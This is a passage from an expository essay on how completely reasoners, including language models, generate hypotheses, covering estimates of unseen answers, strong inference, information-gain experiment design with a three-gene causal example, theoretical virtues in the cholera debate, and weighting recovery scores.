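- The requests must be independent. A model that sees its earlier answers and avoids repeating them could list all 27 block arrangements in one of HypoSpace's problems without a repeat. Every answer would then appear once, and the estimate would be that 100% of the probability lies on unseen answers, although none remained.
- Reworded versions of an answer must count as the same answer. Otherwise they will look like answers seen only once and make the estimate too high.
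- Some of the unseen answers may not fit the evidence. If only four of the six single answers were valid, the estimate for valid unseen answers would be 4/50, or 8%.

Even when the examiner does all this, the estimate predicts only the reasoner's next answer. On d'Aliberti and colleagues' easiest programming problems, GPT-5.6 Sol kept returning a handful of the roughly 222 solutions. If every solution it found for a problem had appeared at least twice, the estimated chance of a new answer would have been zero. That would have been a fair prediction of the next answer, even with more than 200 solutions still missing.

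An answer that a reasoner would never give has no effect on the repeats, so we can't tell from the repeats whether such answers exist. Suppose a model never writes inheritance formulas with four or five operators, the kind that all seven models missed in HypoSpace. Its answers would look the same whether the problem had 29 such formulas or 29,000.

A second reasoner can find valid answers that the first would never produce. Suppose one reasoner finds 20 different valid answers and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The first has found two-thirds of the second's answers. If the second's answers are a fair sample of all the valid ones, the first has found about two-thirds of the full set, so there are about 30 in total. The two reasoners have found 25 between them, which leaves about five that neither has found.

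If the reasoners think alike, they will share more answers and the estimated total will be too low. This is a risk with language models, since Hou and Tang found that these often favour the same answers. People with the same training may also miss the same explanations. If someone had asked fifty of Darwin's colleagues in 1868 to explain heredity, frequent repetition would have suggested that they were running out of ideas, but not that the correct explanation was among them.

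## Choosing experiments and preferring one explanation

A list of explanations helps an investigator decide what to do next. If the explanations predict different results for some experiment, the investigator can run it and rule some of them out. If no available experiment can distinguish them, the investigator has to choose on other grounds or find a course of action that works whichever is true. A missing explanation can make any of these decisions worse, although some omissions are harmless.

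### Keeping several hypotheses in play

In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the geologist Thomas Chamberlin warned that people become attached to their own explanations as parents do to their children. They dwell on the facts that support their explanation and neglect the facts that don't. He recommended developing every reasonable explanation at the same time, so that the investigator has no favourite.

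More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Chamberlin's example was the origin of the Great Lakes. He thought rivers had cut the original valleys, glaciers had deepened them, and the Earth's crust had sagged beneath them. An investigator who considered only glaciers would have found good evidence for them and stopped there. If each of the three causes could be present or absent, there are seven possible explanations with at least one cause, even ignoring how much each cause contributed.

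Chamberlin admitted that it is hard to put several lines of thought into words at once, and that students prefer a single simple answer. More seriously, he gave no way to tell when a list of hypotheses is complete. He expected investigators to be thorough if they worked on all the reasonable hypotheses, but the Oklahoma participants left out many plausible ones and overestimated how much their lists covered. His method may reduce favouritism among the listed hypotheses, but it doesn't supply the missing ones.

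Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, combined Chamberlin's idea with a procedure for eliminating hypotheses:

1. Think of alternative hypotheses.
2. Design an experiment whose possible results would each rule out at least one of them.
3. Carry it out carefully enough to get a clear result.
4. Repeat the process with whatever remains.

Platt credited the rapid progress of molecular biology to scientists who did this systematically. After Watson and Crick proposed that DNA has two strands, for example, biologists asked whether the strands stay together or separate when a cell divides. Meselson and Stahl's experiment showed that they separate.

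Platt also quotes the physicist Leo Szilard, who said that there were only about five ways cells could make proteins, not 50, and that a few experiments would distinguish them. Narrowing five hypotheses to one takes up to four experiments if each rules out a single hypothesis, and at most three if each rules out half of those remaining. For 50 hypotheses, the corresponding limits are 49 and six.

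O'Donohue and Buchanan (2001), in *The Weakness of Strong Inference*, object that Platt never showed that successful sciences use his method more than less successful ones do. They also raise Duhem's point that a prediction may fail because an auxiliary assumption is false. Platt had a partial answer to this, since the molecular biologists he admired listed possible experimental errors alongside the rival explanations. He had no comparable answer to their objection that nobody can list every alternative.

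This gap may sometimes make strong inference worse than a simpler method. McDonald (1992), in *Is strong inference really superior to simple inference?*, reviews an experiment in which people who used strong tests were much less likely to find or approximate the truth than people who used simple tests of a false hypothesis. McDonald concludes that the better method depends on how the truth relates to the explanations that come to mind most easily.

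### Three causal graphs and a choice of experiment

A small example shows how elimination can go wrong. Suppose an investigator measures the activity of three genes, X, Y and Z, and her observations leave three possible causal graphs, which form a Markov equivalence class. She can change one gene's activity and see which of the others respond. Assume that she detects every response and that no effects cancel out.

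| True graph | If she changes X | If she changes Y | If she changes Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | Y and Z respond | only Z responds | nothing responds |
| X ← Y ← Z | nothing responds | only X responds | X and Y respond |
| X ← Y → Z | nothing responds | X and Z respond | nothing responds |

Changing Y is the best choice because each graph predicts a different result. Changing X can confirm or rule out the first graph, but it can't distinguish between the other two.

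Information theory puts a number on the difference. If the hypotheses have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the investigator's uncertainty, or *entropy*, is

H = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

Entropy measures uncertainty in *bits*. One bit is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Three equally likely graphs have an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Changing Y removes all of this uncertainty. Changing X identifies the first graph one time in three. Otherwise, it leaves two equally likely graphs, or one bit of uncertainty. On average it leaves 2/3 × 1 = 0.667 bits, so the investigator gains 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits.

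Suppose she never thought of the third graph, the fork. She has two equally likely graphs, and changing either X or Y would tell them apart. Each experiment seems to yield one bit of information, so she has no reason to prefer changing Y.

If the fork is true and she changes X, neither Y nor Z responds. The reversed chain, X ← Y ← Z, is the only graph on her list that fits this result, so she concludes that she has proved it. She will then expect X and Y to respond when she changes Z, but neither will. If she had changed Y instead of X, both X and Z would have responded. Neither graph on her list predicts that, so she would have discovered that the list was incomplete.

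### The general rule and its weak point

The same calculation works for any list of hypotheses and any experiment with results *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on:

expected information gain = H before − [P(*r*₁) × H after *r*₁ + P(*r*₂) × H after *r*₂ + …]

The rule is to choose the experiment with the largest expected gain in information, given what the investigator already knows. Paninski (2005) cites the statistician Dennis Lindley's 1956 work as an early use of the idea. When every hypothesis predicts a definite result, the best experiment is the one whose result is hardest to predict. In the yeast data used in HypoSpace, for instance, the double deletion that proved lethal eliminated far more hypotheses than the others did. When measurements are noisy, a result can be unpredictable without being informative, as a coin toss would be in a study of genes.

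David MacKay conceded in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* that measures of this kind assume the hypothesis space is correct, and that this might be their main weakness. Once the investigator who missed the fork has only one graph left on her list, her entropy is zero, so the expected gain from any further experiment is also zero. If she follows the rule strictly, she stops, even though changing Y or Z would expose her mistake.

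A wrong model does extra damage when investigators use it to choose which data to collect, as *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) explains. An investigator who is sure that a relationship is a straight line learns most about its slope by measuring at the two ends of the range. But the line *y* = *x* and the curve *y* = *x*² agree at 0 and 1 and differ in between, so an investigator who measures only at those two points can't tell which is right.

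Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats the problem as a game in which nature may distort the investigator's model by a limited amount, and the investigator picks the experiment that does best in the worst case. Someone still has to set that limit. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) uses separate measures for experiments that are efficient if the model is right and experiments that would reveal a faulty model. The investigator needs the second kind when she has one graph left. A simple example is repeating the test on a different gene, even when the result seems certain.

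### How many experiments identify a causal graph

The three genes needed only one well-chosen experiment because observation had already eliminated 22 of the 25 possible graphs. The totals described earlier, which Eberhardt and colleagues proved for any graph, depend on what randomising a variable hides. Randomising V cuts it off from its causes, so the experiment shows whether V directly affects W but not whether W affects V. If V doesn't directly affect W, the investigator needs another test to tell whether there is an arrow from W to V or no arrow between them. Randomising both at once reveals nothing about their connection.

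With 16 variables, an investigator can use four experiments to ensure that, for every pair, at least one experiment randomises one variable and not the other. Each variable gets a different four-digit binary number, from 0000 to 1111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second does the same for the second digit, and so on. This works because any two of the numbers differ in at least one digit. A fifth round, with no randomisation, shows which pairs have an arrow between them.

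If the investigator can randomise at most *k* of N variables at a time, with *k* less than half of N, the number of experiments becomes

(N/*k* − 1) + (N/2*k*) × log₂ *k*

For 16 variables and a limit of four, this is 3 + 2 × 2 = 7 experiments, compared with 15 when she randomises one at a time.

These numbers guarantee success even with the least convenient graph and the unluckiest order of experiments, but they assume no hidden common causes, no feedback and no errors about which variables are independent. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) instead analyses how well an investigator does on average when she perturbs single variables chosen at random, and it allows some hidden causes. In random graphs with many arrows, the expected share of arrows she gets the wrong way round falls towards zero as the number of variables grows. In sparse graphs, which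 are probably more realistic, the paper proves only that this share stays below a constant.

### When no experiment settles the matter

Ideally, evidence eliminates every explanation but one. In a 2010 paper, the philosopher Alexander Bird calls this "Holmesian inference" and gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, who identified a cause of childbed fever. Peter Lipton had used the same case to illustrate choosing an explanation for its "loveliness", meaning how much understanding it would provide if true.

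When elimination leaves several candidates, scientists often prefer one that is simple, unifies different facts or fits well with accepted theories. Philosophers call such qualities *theoretical virtues*. Many scientific realists think a theory with these virtues is more likely to be true, but van Fraassen thinks the virtues are reasons to use or investigate a theory, not to believe it.

Simplicity sometimes counts as ordinary evidence. Suppose a reading must be 7 under one hypothesis, but under another could be any whole number from 1 to 10 with equal probability. A reading of 7 favours the first hypothesis by a factor of ten, because the second, more flexible hypothesis spreads its probability over ten results. But this doesn't help us choose between two hypotheses that agree on the probability of every result, such as Apollonius's two accounts of the Sun's motion. There, a preference for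 simplicity can only affect the probabilities people start with, and realists need another argument that the world tends to be simple. Agreement among reasoners doesn't provide one, since language models also favour simple answers.

Dana Tulodziecki (2025), in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, argues that the virtues often fail to break ties between theories even if they indicate truth. Serious rivals usually all have some virtues, and nobody has a principled way to weigh one virtue against another. In a made-up case, theory A scores 8 for explanatory power and 3 for simplicity, while theory B scores 5 and 7. B wins 12 to 11 if the virtues count equally, but A wins 19 to 17 if explanatory power counts double. The scores themselves could also be disputed.

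Her main historical example is cholera in the mid-nineteenth century. The London physician John Snow thought people caught it by swallowing contaminated water. This explained why miners caught cholera even though they worked far from foul air, because mines had no toilets or washbasins and the men ate with dirty hands. It also explained why most workers at a brewery in the middle of an outbreak escaped the disease, since they drank beer. Snow correctly predicted that in a district where two companies supplied water to 300,000 people, deaths would depend on which company's water people drank.

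The rival theory blamed *miasmas*, poisonous vapours from rotting matter. It explained why cholera was worse in hot weather and in crowded, low-lying places, and why quarantines failed. It also made new predictions. The statistician William Farr derived an equation for how cholera deaths fell with elevation, and later figures matched it closely, although it eventually failed. Low-lying places also tended to receive other people's sewage, so the miasma theory could predict where people would die even though it had the wrong cause.

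A realist can correctly reply that a sign of truth doesn't have to be infallible, so one false theory with many virtues doesn't prove that virtues are useless as evidence. But this gives little help in choosing between serious rivals, which usually all have some virtues. Experts disagreed about cholera for decades, until new evidence settled the matter. During the 1866 epidemic, Farr himself helped to collect data that supported Snow.

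Tulodziecki proposes that a theory's virtue matters when it helps scientists reach one of their current goals, which include finding the truth, gaining understanding and solving particular problems. In the dispute over continental drift, Alfred Wegener's supporters valued his theory because it connected evidence from many fields. Specialists wanted detailed solutions in their own fields and complained that he had no plausible mechanism for moving continents. The claim that fairies cause everything unifies all the facts, but it doesn't help anyone answer a scientific question.

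This explains why scientists can reasonably pursue different theories at the same time. It is less useful to someone deciding which theory to believe, and van Fraassen could accept most of it, since he already agreed that virtues are reasons to investigate a theory. Woodward (2024), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, argues that finding explanations is a goal in its own right, which a search for simple or unifying hypotheses cannot replace. On this view, an investigator who prefers the simplest of several candidates still has to find out which one explains the facts.

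### Which missing explanations matter

An investigator doesn't always need to choose between the explanations that fit her data. Suppose she has changed X and nothing responded, which leaves the reversed chain and the fork. If she wants to lower the activity of X by suppressing Y, she can go ahead, because Y affects X in both graphs. She would make the same decision if she had never thought of the fork. But if she can only act on Z, overlooking the fork could lead her to use a treatment that has no effect, because Z affects X in the reversed chain but not in the fork.

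The best experiment also depends on how the results will be used. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, point out that data can be informative about a model without helping much with the predictions people need. They therefore measure the information gained about those predictions rather than about the model. The table applies this idea to the three graphs, for someone who only wants to know whether Y affects X.

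| Experiment | Information about which graph is true | Information about whether Y affects X |
|---|---|---|
| Change X | 0.92 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Change Y | 1.58 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Change Z | 0.92 bits | 0.25 bits |

Y affects X in two of the three graphs, so there are initially 0.92 bits of uncertainty about whether Y affects X. Changing X removes all of this uncertainty, even though two graphs may remain. Changing Z usually leaves the first chain and the fork, and Y affects X only in the fork.

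Many decisions therefore don't require finding every explanation, but plans can change. A biologist who has kept only one signalling network for each behaviour may later want a drug that blocks a particular link, and will then need the discarded networks too. Omitting an explanation is completely safe in practice only if one on the list agrees with it about every use that might come up.

Recovery scores usually count every explanation equally, even when several lead to the same decision. Two reasoners who each find two of the three graphs both score 67%. But the one who lists the two chains has covered both possible answers to whether Y affects X, while the one who lists the reversed chain and the fork has covered only "yes" and may see no need for an experiment. A score for choosing experiments should group the explanations that lead to the same decision and count how many groups the reasoner's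 list covers.

The groups may also need different weights. The Oklahoma researchers weighted university majors by probability, which makes sense when all mistakes are about equally bad. But suppose a patient's chest pain has a 70% chance of being a muscle strain, 25% of being acid reflux and 5% of being a heart attack, and that missing the heart attack would do 100 times as much harm as missing either of the others. Multiplying probability by harm gives weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 5.

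| Explanations found | Equal weights | Weighted by probability | Weighted by probability and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strain and reflux | 67% | 95% | 16% |
| Strain and heart attack | 67% | 75% | 96% |

The two lists swap rank between the last two columns, so a weighted score means little unless the examiner states the weights and the decision they are for. HypoSpace's problems have no planned use and no probabilities attached, so equal weights are reasonable for measuring how thoroughly a model searches. An examiner could publish the explanations each model found and missed along with the score, so that other people can judge whether that search would serve their purposes.
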